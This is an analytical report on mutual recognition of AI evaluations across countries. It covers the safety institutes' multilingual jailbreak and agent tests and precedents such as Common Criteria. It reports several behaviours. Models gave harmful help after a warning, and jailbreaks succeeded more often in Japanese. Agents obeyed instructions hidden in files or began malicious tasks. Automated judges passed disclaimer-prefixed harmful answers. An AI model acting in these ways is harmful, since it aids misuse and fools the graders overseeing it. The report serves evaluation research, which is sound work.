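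Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, compared American certified accountants with two groups of German-speaking accountants, one reading the expressions in German and the other in English. If the two German-speaking groups differ, translation is a likely reason. If the Americans differ from the German speakers who read the same English words, translation can't be the reason, and the accountants' own language and culture probably matter.

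Doupnik and Richter found statistically significant differences between the three groups. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the differences were not necessarily large enough to change many companies' accounts. The study found evidence of both effects, but the effect of language and culture was more widespread, so a perfect German translation would not have removed all the disagreement.

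Salleh, Gardner and colleagues later avoided translation in *The Interpretation Of In Context Verbal Probability Expressions* by giving ten expressions in English to accounting students at British universities whose native language was Chinese or English. That approach would also suit AI assessors, since many of them will work from English standards whatever their first language.

Accountants in the same country can also interpret the same term differently. Patel, Warnakulasuriya and Psaros (2003), in *A Study of Uncertainty Expressions in Australian Accounting and Auditing Standards*, found that Australian auditors varied considerably in how they read terms such as "reasonable assurance". A study of disagreement between Seoul and Paris therefore needs to measure disagreement within each city as well, or it may attribute differences between individuals to differences between countries.

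### One grading guide, ten languages

The AI institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint test, a small pilot using one of Meta's open Llama models. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a proof of concept for testing across borders.

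The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, offers much more to compare. The network presented a first account in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions).

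Graders shared a guide. For most prompts, an answer was acceptable if it gave facts without promoting, enabling, endorsing or encouraging harm. Speakers of each language graded the answers, and so did a third AI model, which the institutes call a judge.

When a model passed in English but failed in another language, or the reverse, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches to real differences in what the model wrote rather than to the graders. In the Japanese institute's own run, for example, jailbreaking prompts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, a difference that no definition of "robust" would remove.

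In the remaining cases, graders using the same guide disagreed about very similar answers. One prompt asked how a rogue agent had disabled copyright protection, and the model listed similar methods in English and French. The English grader thought the list was too vague to act on, but the French grader thought it was detailed enough. Both had to judge for themselves what counts as "enabling" harm, because the guide couldn't settle it.

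Graders also differed over warnings. Many answers began by calling an act illegal and then explained how to do it. The guide lists one such answer as an example of an unacceptable response. But the Cantonese grader, who tried to follow the guide strictly, concluded that it required accepting an answer that warned against fake news videos and then gave details that would help someone make them. The grader applied this reading despite finding it questionable.

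In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed significantly, and the same reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. The Korean team recommends several grades instead of just "acceptable" and "unacceptable". More grades would describe borderline answers better, but they would give reviewers more ways to disagree, and someone would still have to decide which grades count as a pass.

Some tests changed meaning when they were used in another language or country. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". Another prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as protected by copyright, but the Cantonese grader was judging answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired and reproducing the poem would have been legal under copyright law.

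### How often do human and automated graders agree?

Automated judges could save regulators a lot of work, and two countries that used the same judge could avoid some differences between human graders. But in six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with humans in more than 5% of cases, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The judge's most common error was to accept an answer because it began with a warning, and to miss the harmful help that followed.

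Overall agreement can make a judge look better than it is. The percentages below are calculated from the Japanese institute's detailed counts for 400 answers from each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that humans found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, answers the judge also rejected | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Same verdict from human and judge | 360 (90%) | 381 (95%) |
| Agreement if the judge had accepted everything | 319 (80%) | 370 (92.5%) |

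The judge agreed with humans more often about Model 2 but missed a larger share of its unacceptable answers. Because Model 2 gave few bad answers, a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with humans 92.5% of the time. A foreign regulator should therefore ask what share of failures the judge caught as well as how often it agreed with humans.

The human graders could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. In their next exercise, the institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet.

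### Agents are harder to grade

That third exercise covered agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests. In the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. To pass, an agent had to refuse malicious requests, ignore harmful instructions hidden in files or web pages, and complete harmless tasks safely. The larger model passed about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one about 14% to 35%.

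Two AI judges graded the results. One disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. These rates are higher than in the second exercise, although the models and tasks also differed. The judges were usually more lenient than humans, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter. Sometimes an agent began a malicious task but stopped to ask a question. Humans failed it for starting, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

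People also disagreed about whether an agent can safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, so the same action could be graded as a pass or a leak. Some graders marked hard cases "not applicable", while others forced themselves to pick pass or fail. Seah and colleagues left out the "not applicable" cases when they compared humans with judges, so a team that used the label freely could appear to agree more with the judge because it had removed the hardest cases.

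The national appendices allow a rough check on whether human graders agree. Australia and Japan both report English results for 25 harmless but risky tasks about sensitive information. For the larger model, their pass rates differ by one task (72% and 68%). For the smaller model, Australia reports three passes (12%) and Japan reports seven (28%). Both teams appear to have graded the same runs, because Singapore ran the English tests and the two institutes checked its grades. Australia attributes its low figure mainly to failed tool calls, which the Japanese graders may have treated differently. The gap suggests that institutes can differ, but 25 tasks are too few to estimate reliably by how much.

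An agent can also pass a test for different reasons. The smaller model resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team that graded the Farsi results suspects this was because the model was worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects such agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves. Two graders could agree on every one of these passes and both be wrong to call the agent safe.

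In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea followed up with more realistic tests of how agents leak data during routine work, partly because human and automated graders had differed over tasks and their context (Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute, 2026).

### When only the settings change

The other tests in the third exercise require almost no judgment from a grader. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models hacking puzzles, which an agent solves by finding and submitting a hidden string of text. Nobody has to interpret "harmful" or "robust" to score the answer. The institutes then varied the test settings.

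The choice of puzzles mattered most. With the standard instructions, one model succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the Intercode set but only about 11% on Cybench, which has harder, professional-level puzzles. Two laboratories could therefore agree on what "cyber capability" means and still report very different scores for the same model.

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the first model's average Intercode score by about 39% but changed the second model's score little. Other settings already limited the second model's randomness, which may explain the difference. In a separate experiment on fraud and data leaks, South Korea varied the temperature for another model and found no significant effect. Requiring every laboratory to use the same temperature would make results easier to compare, but it could favour models that work well at that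 temperature.

Other changes mattered less than the institutes expected. Doubling the models' limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (small pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. An agent without its Python tool, for example, could often run Python through another tool, though it used far more tokens. These results come from two models that struggled with the harder puzzles, and a more capable model might make better use of a higher limit.

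The same model can get a different score depending on how many attempts it is given. Two models each tried 79 Intercode puzzles ten times, and each had a mixture of successes and failures on about half of the puzzles (49% for one model and 57% for the other). Suppose an agent solves a puzzle in three attempts out of ten. A laboratory that reports the average gives it 30%, while one that counts any success reports the puzzle as solved. Averaging makes sense for predicting how often a customer's agent will work, and counting any success makes sense for estimating what a patient attacker could do.

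Faulty tests also affected the scores. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Keyword searches found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, so the faults don't explain every failure. But a laboratory that fixed them might report a higher score for the same model.

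### Which disagreements can a definition fix?

| Cause of disagreement | Example from the joint tests | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Whether a warning makes harmful advice acceptable | A clearer rule with examples of borderline answers |
| Graders | A Korean reviewer changes a verdict on a second reading | Several graders who can't see each other's verdicts |
| The model's language | Attacks work more often in Japanese than in English | Tests in each language, reported separately |
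| Translation and local law | "Forge" becomes "copy", or a copyright has expired | Local review of the prompts before testing |
| Test settings | A higher temperature lowers one model's score | The same settings, or a report that states them |

These causes can overlap, but an experiment could separate some of them. Graders in countries A and B would grade the same 100 saved answers, which rules out differences in the model's behaviour and the settings. Suppose a grader in A who repeats the work a month later gives the same verdict on 94 answers, two graders in A agree on 90, and a grader in A agrees with one in B on 84. Since two graders within A already disagree on 10 answers, about 10 of the 16 disagreements between the countries would be expected even within one country. The other six or so might come from how the two countries read the guide, and a better definition could reduce them.

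The climate and accounting experiments apply best to words that describe quantities. If a standard calls a program's loss of accuracy "small", readers will probably disagree about how small, and printing "at most 5 percentage points" beside the word should help. "Enabling harm" is much harder to express as a number. Worked examples are the nearest substitute, but the AI graders already had some and still disagreed, so the examples would need to include borderline cases.

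Both kinds of experiment measured how people understood words, but people can understand a word differently and still reach the same verdict. If one person takes "very likely" to mean over 90% and another takes it to mean over 70%, they will disagree only about events with probabilities between those figures. Similarly, the share of AI systems that two countries judge differently depends on how many fall between their thresholds. A glossary may therefore seem to work well when assessors test it on easy cases, yet fail on borderline ones.

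AI assessors have some advantages over the people in the climate study, because they can train together, discuss hard cases and ask whoever wrote a standard what it means. But the Australian auditors had professional training, and their judgments still varied. Unlike the climate readers, assessors may also have a reason to favour one interpretation, such as a client who wants a certificate.

### What the institutes agree on

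The network set out what its members agree on in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Its members agree that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately with its uncertainty. Evaluators should choose settings to suit the purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or imitating ordinary use. They should also check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, and consider different languages and cultures.

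Following these principles would have exposed several of the problems above, including the misnamed file. They mostly cover how to run and report a test, and they don't specify which results count as a pass. Two institutes could follow all of them and still disagree about the doctor and the patient's data, though each could see why they disagreed.

Members also agree that policymakers should be able to understand the main findings. The climate study suggests that readers could easily misread a headline calling a model "very likely safe", even though the wording is simple. Putting a number beside the phrase would help prevent this.

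Members haven't settled several questions, including which measures to prioritise, how flexible report templates should be, whether every evaluation needs a "risk model" (a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm), and how much to publish. A full description lets another country repeat a test, but it could also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

The most important open question for mutual recognition may be how to test whole AI systems, not just the models inside them. The joint exercises mostly compared models, with simple tools added for the agents, but the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the whole system. Britain, which coordinates the network in 2026, promised more detailed best-practice guidance later in the year.

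## When has mutual recognition worked, and what made it work?

The AI institutes' joint tests don't oblige any country to accept another's conclusions. Governments have agreed to do so for other products, including firewalls, radio equipment and medicines, and some of these agreements are more than 25 years old. Several are used daily, but others never started.

| Agreement | What each side accepts | How the sides built confidence | What happened |
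|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, 2000 | Security certificates based on a shared standard | Experts watched each other's certification schemes at work | 36 participants by 2025, but narrower recognition since 2014 |
| EU-US, telecoms equipment and radio interference, 1998 | Foreign laboratories' tests against the importer's rules | Accreditation and a transition period | In use since early 2001 |
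| EU-US, electrical safety, 1998 | The same | The sides disagreed about who should check the laboratories | Never used |
| EU-US, medicines, 1998 | Factory inspections | An assessment that the sides didn't finish | Never fully used |
| EU-US, medicines, revised in 2017 | Factory inspections | Separate assessments of each inspectorate | All 28 EU countries covered by July 2019 |
| EU-US, marine equipment, 2004 | The foreign rules themselves | Both sides already followed the same international conventions | In use |

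### Common Criteria

In the early 1990s, European and North American governments used different criteria to evaluate the security of computer products, so a company that sold firewalls to several of them could need several evaluations. The governments merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, first published in 1996 and now the international standard ISO/IEC 15408. It gives evaluators a catalogue of defined security requirements, and a companion standard describes the work they must do to check each one.

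A developer writes down what its product is supposed to protect against, and a laboratory tests those claims. A national certification scheme then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. Seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL 1 to EAL 7, describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. Windows 2000 received an EAL 4 certificate in 2002, but against requirements that assumed its users weren't hostile. A buyer who planned to connect it to the open internet would have learned little from the EAL 4 rating without knowing about that assumption.

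Under the Common Criteria arrangement of May 2000, governments accept each other's product certificates. They share a text, but they also check each other's schemes. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other participating countries watch its scheme certify real products, and similar checks follow about every five years. A country without a scheme can join and accept the others' certificates. Common Criteria's *News and Events* reports 36 participants in August 2025, and 18 schemes that could issue certificates in March 2023.

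The participants later reduced what they accept. NIAP, which runs the American scheme, used to recognise foreign certificates from EAL 1 to EAL 4. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, a new arrangement ratified on 8 September 2014 generally recognises certificates only up to EAL 2. The arrangement also covers certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", if evaluators use the profile strictly as intended. Such a profile sets requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and includes specific tests that companies, laboratories and governments wrote together.

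At the higher levels, evaluators rely more on their own judgement, for instance about how much time and skill an attacker would need. Governments wanted results that another laboratory could reproduce. After 2014, governments still shared the definitions of EAL 3 and EAL 4, but they no longer considered that enough reason to accept the certificates.

A smaller group of European countries kept accepting each other's evaluations at higher levels. For smart cards, such as bank cards, their laboratories shared a list of known attacks and a points system for rating them. An attack scores more points if it takes longer, or needs more expertise or rarer equipment. AI evaluators have no widely accepted equivalent for prompt injection. They could build one the same way, by rating real attacks together, which would probably help more than trying again to define "robust".

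Recognition can also spread a mistake. In 2017, a team led from Masaryk University found that certified chips from the manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys for years. Estonia, which used the chips in its identity cards, had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 of them. Countries that accept an existing evaluation usually don't commission a second, independent one, although that might have missed the flaw too.

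Britain stopped issuing certificates in October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and that demand from developers and buyers was limited. Britain still accepts certificates from other countries under the arrangement, which is less expensive than issuing its own. New Zealand made the same change two years later.

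### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998, and it took effect that December. Its six annexes covered telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and medicines.

Under the telecommunications and interference annexes, a laboratory in the exporting country tests products against the importing country's rules. American rules, for example, limit radio emissions from home electronics to 100 microvolts per metre at a distance of three metres, for frequencies between 30 and 88 megahertz. A laboratory in Stuttgart can check whether a product meets that limit even if nobody in the EU agrees with it. These two annexes and the one on boats were in use by early 2001.

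The electrical safety annex used the same approach but failed. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration approves the laboratories that certify electrical equipment for American workplaces. It wanted to assess European laboratories itself, while the European side expected it to rely on the national authorities that had designated them. They disagreed about who could judge a laboratory competent, which a better definition of "electrical safety" would not have settled. The medical devices annex also stalled, during the period meant for the two sides to build confidence in each other's assessors.

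### How the medicines annex recovered

The medicines annex covered inspections of whether factories follow good manufacturing practice, which includes clean equipment and accurate records. The 1998 text gave two definitions of that term, one American and one European. Under the text, two regulatory systems could be equivalent without having identical procedures, so having two definitions didn't rule out recognition. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to assess the inspectorates of the 15 countries then in the EU, and it hadn't finished when the period ended in late 2001.

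In 2012 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to rely on foreign inspections if it found the foreign inspectorate capable of meeting American requirements. From 2014, FDA staff observed the audits in which EU countries check each other's inspectorates. The two sides revised the annex in January 2017. The new text has one broad description of good manufacturing practice, but each side kept its own detailed rules and its own test for accepting an inspectorate. The EU had to decide whether the FDA was "equivalent", while the FDA had to decide whether each European inspectorate was "capable".

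The European Commission accepted the FDA in June 2017. Recognition began on 1 November 2017 with eight EU countries, and the FDA accepted the last of the 28, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. All 28 countries applied the same EU legislation with the same definitions, yet the FDA assessed them separately and accepted the last country 20 months after the first group. It accepted Germany, where the individual states run inspectorates, second to last.

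Under the annex, inspectors could spend their time on factories in other parts of the world, and from July 2019 European importers no longer had to re-test each batch of medicine made and tested in the United States. Either side may still inspect a factory itself. The annex at first left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma, and it was extended to veterinary medicines in 2023.

### Which kind of recognition needs agreed definitions?

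A foreign laboratory can test to the importing country's rules even if the two countries define terms differently, as long as the importer's definitions are precise. If country B requires the skin program to reach 90% for each group of patients, a laboratory in country A can run that test even though A's own regulator pools the groups. Article 39 of the AI Act allows for this kind of recognition. The arrangement fails if B requires only that the program be "robust", because the laboratory then has to guess what B would test.

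Accepting the foreign rules themselves is much more demanding. The EU and the United States did this for marine equipment in a separate 2004 agreement, under which each accepts listed products that meet the other's requirements. Both sets of requirements implement International Maritime Organization conventions, so the two sides had already agreed on most of the substance, including terms and tests, before they negotiated recognition.

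Australia and New Zealand practise mutual recognition with less agreement on definitions. Since May 1998, a shop in Sydney has been able to sell most goods that are legal to sell in New Zealand, even if they don't meet Australian product rules. The two countries have similar legal systems and trust each other's regulators, but they still exempted some sensitive goods, including medicines. Mutual recognition can therefore work without agreed definitions, but only if each government accepts that some imports will meet a different standard.

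The medicines annex lies between these two approaches. Inspectors work under their own law, and the regulator abroad accepts their reports because it has checked that the inspectors can find what it needs to know. In an AI version, Korean evaluators might test the bank's hiring program under Korean procedures but include the error counts and override tests that a French authority needs. France would have to know how good the Korean evaluators were, and both sides would have to understand the items in the report the same way, but they wouldn't need a common definition of "human oversight".

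### Two meanings of a "portable" evaluation

Several proposals would make AI evaluations easier to use in more than one country, but they use "portable" in different ways. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper, propose a group of independent researchers to maintain EU standards for evaluating general-purpose models. They want evaluations to have four qualities:

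- Internal validity: the result is correct for the test conditions and isn't a product of faulty methods.
- External validity: the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test.
- Reproducibility: the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.
- Portability: different organisations can run and assess the evaluation on their own equipment, for example with shared software.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to document their evaluations for the EU's AI Office. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that every such report include a summary in a standard format, stating the model version, the evaluators' access, the statistical tests, the hazards covered and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation met its own threshold. Without a common format,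 a developer might have to prepare five different packages of documentation.

An evaluation can be portable in one sense and not the other. For example, a hacking test might run on any laboratory's computers, but the published report might omit how many attempts the model had. Paskov and colleagues would be fairly satisfied with the test, but Christoph's regulator in Canberra couldn't use the report. A test of biological knowledge could have the opposite problem if the report is thorough but the questions are too dangerous to share.

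The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models adopted part of this list. Its appendix on evaluations requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. That summary doesn't mention portability, the quality most useful to a foreign regulator.

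Christoph expects a common format to spread because it would be cheaper than a separate evaluation for each country. That seems plausible for countries that mainly import AI. But Christoph concedes that governments with industrial ambitions may prefer their own system, even if it costs more, because it builds up local evaluators.

### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluation

The FDA could assess a European inspectorate because it knew what a competent inspectorate looks like. AI has a partial counterpart in AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in its first version in December 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise its conditions:

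- Access: evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings.
- Computing power: they have enough to explore and to repeat tests.
- Time: they have enough for a thorough assessment.
- Autonomy: they decide on the scope and methods, and on how to present the results.

AEF-1 also covers transparency about methods. Its conditions concern how evaluators work, so two countries could both require AEF-1 while setting different pass marks. If a developer gave evaluators three days with a model and kept a veto over their report, a foreign regulator would have good reason to discount a favourable result, whatever definition of safety the evaluators had used.

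Good conditions don't guarantee good evaluators. A team with six months, full access and complete freedom could still choose a bad test or make statistical mistakes. Common Criteria tests competence more directly by having outside experts watch a scheme at work. Christoph suggests that the European Commission endorse minimum conditions based on AEF-1 and create a simple accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

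Adan and colleagues argue that the conditions in standards such as AEF-1 may be unrealistic for evaluators elsewhere, because organisations that already had the necessary infrastructure did most of the drafting. They studied the roles of ten institutes in the network's three published joint exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud and phishing tasks and graded answers in Kiswahili, but the public record doesn't show it running a model. It may have run one without anyone reporting it, or the institutes may have divided the work by agreement.

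A mutual recognition agreement can be one-sided in practice. About half the participants in Common Criteria accept certificates but don't issue them. A small country may be happy with that for firewalls, but it's less satisfactory for chatbots. If only a few rich countries can run the tests, finding a failure that occurs mainly in Kiswahili depends on someone in Singapore or London deciding to look for it.

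### The case that recognition is premature

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version of a system and a defined use. If the developer updates the model, evaluators should review the finding. A finding also shouldn't transfer automatically to another country, group of users or workflow, because the system may perform differently.

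The older agreements had more time than an agreement on AI evaluations would have. Common Criteria certificates stay on the main list for five years before moving to an archive. The FDA took 20 months to get from the first eight countries to the last, and an AI developer that released a model every four months would have released five in that time. Common Criteria also has a procedure for keeping a certificate after a minor change to the product. A software company can often point to the few lines of code it changed, but further training can change most of a model's internal numbers, so the developer can't easily tell which old test results still hold.

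The lack of common testing methods is another obstacle. The network's July 2026 guidance is a step towards common practice among its ten members, but it covers only automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, which is what a recognised certificate would contain.

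Qualified evaluators are scarce, as Paskov and colleagues and Christoph note, and governments have only begun to decide who qualifies. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 under which a state agency will designate independent verification organisations, though developers don't have to use them. Connecticut plans a pilot with up to five such organisations. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits. Many of the American laws and bills acknowledge that standards for assessing AI tools and evaluators aren't yet settled. A foreign government copying the FDA's approach would have to assess evaluators against criteria that the evaluators' own governments are still writing.

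Duplicate evaluations can also be useful while methods are uncertain. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lists mutual recognition of evaluation results as an option for the EU's AI Office and the British institute, but also suggests that the two interpret some results separately to learn more about uncertain methods. If both reach the same conclusion independently, that is better evidence than one body accepting the other's conclusion. A mutual recognition agreement would also have been one-sided in March 2025, since the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none.

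### What countries could recognise now

These are good arguments against accepting foreign verdicts, but much weaker ones against accepting foreign test data. Kalkar and colleagues object to findings that transfer automatically, and findings don't transfer automatically when a regulator reads the raw results, checks the model version and applies its own pass mark. Christoph accordingly proposes that regulators agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report "without full mutual recognition", so they could keep their own safety standards.

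Some of the groundwork for mutual recognition exists. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to publish enough information for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. The network's guidance recommends that evaluators use the same scoring criteria and graders whenever they compare models. It also advises checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample, which would help a foreign regulator detect lenient automated graders like those found in the joint tests.

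A regulator can verify another laboratory's data by rechecking a sample. Suppose a laboratory in A sends B the skin program's answers to 1,000 photographs. B picks 100 at random, reruns the same version of the program and has its own doctors check the labels. If it finds no discrepancies, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the 1,000 records are wrong. After rechecking only a tenth of the records, B can apply its own limits to the rest.

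This works best for tests with clear answers and data that governments can share, and badly for tests of the most dangerous abilities. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute favours openness by default but would have evaluators withhold sensitive details, such as datasets about chemical or biological weapons and insights into successful attacks. Two governments with close security ties might exchange such data in confidence. Others would have to rely on the evaluator's reputation, and that kind of trust took longest to build in the older agreements.

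Governments could start building that trust before they sign an agreement. If each of the network's ten members assessed the other nine separately, they would need 90 assessments, but joint visits on the Common Criteria model would reduce that to ten. A small team from several members could watch each institute evaluate a real model, from the choice of test to the final report, and record any decisions the team would have made differently. Recognition could then begin with one type of test and the few institutes that had done it well, as the medicines annex began with eight countries. It should lapse for any model that the developer retrains after the evaluation.
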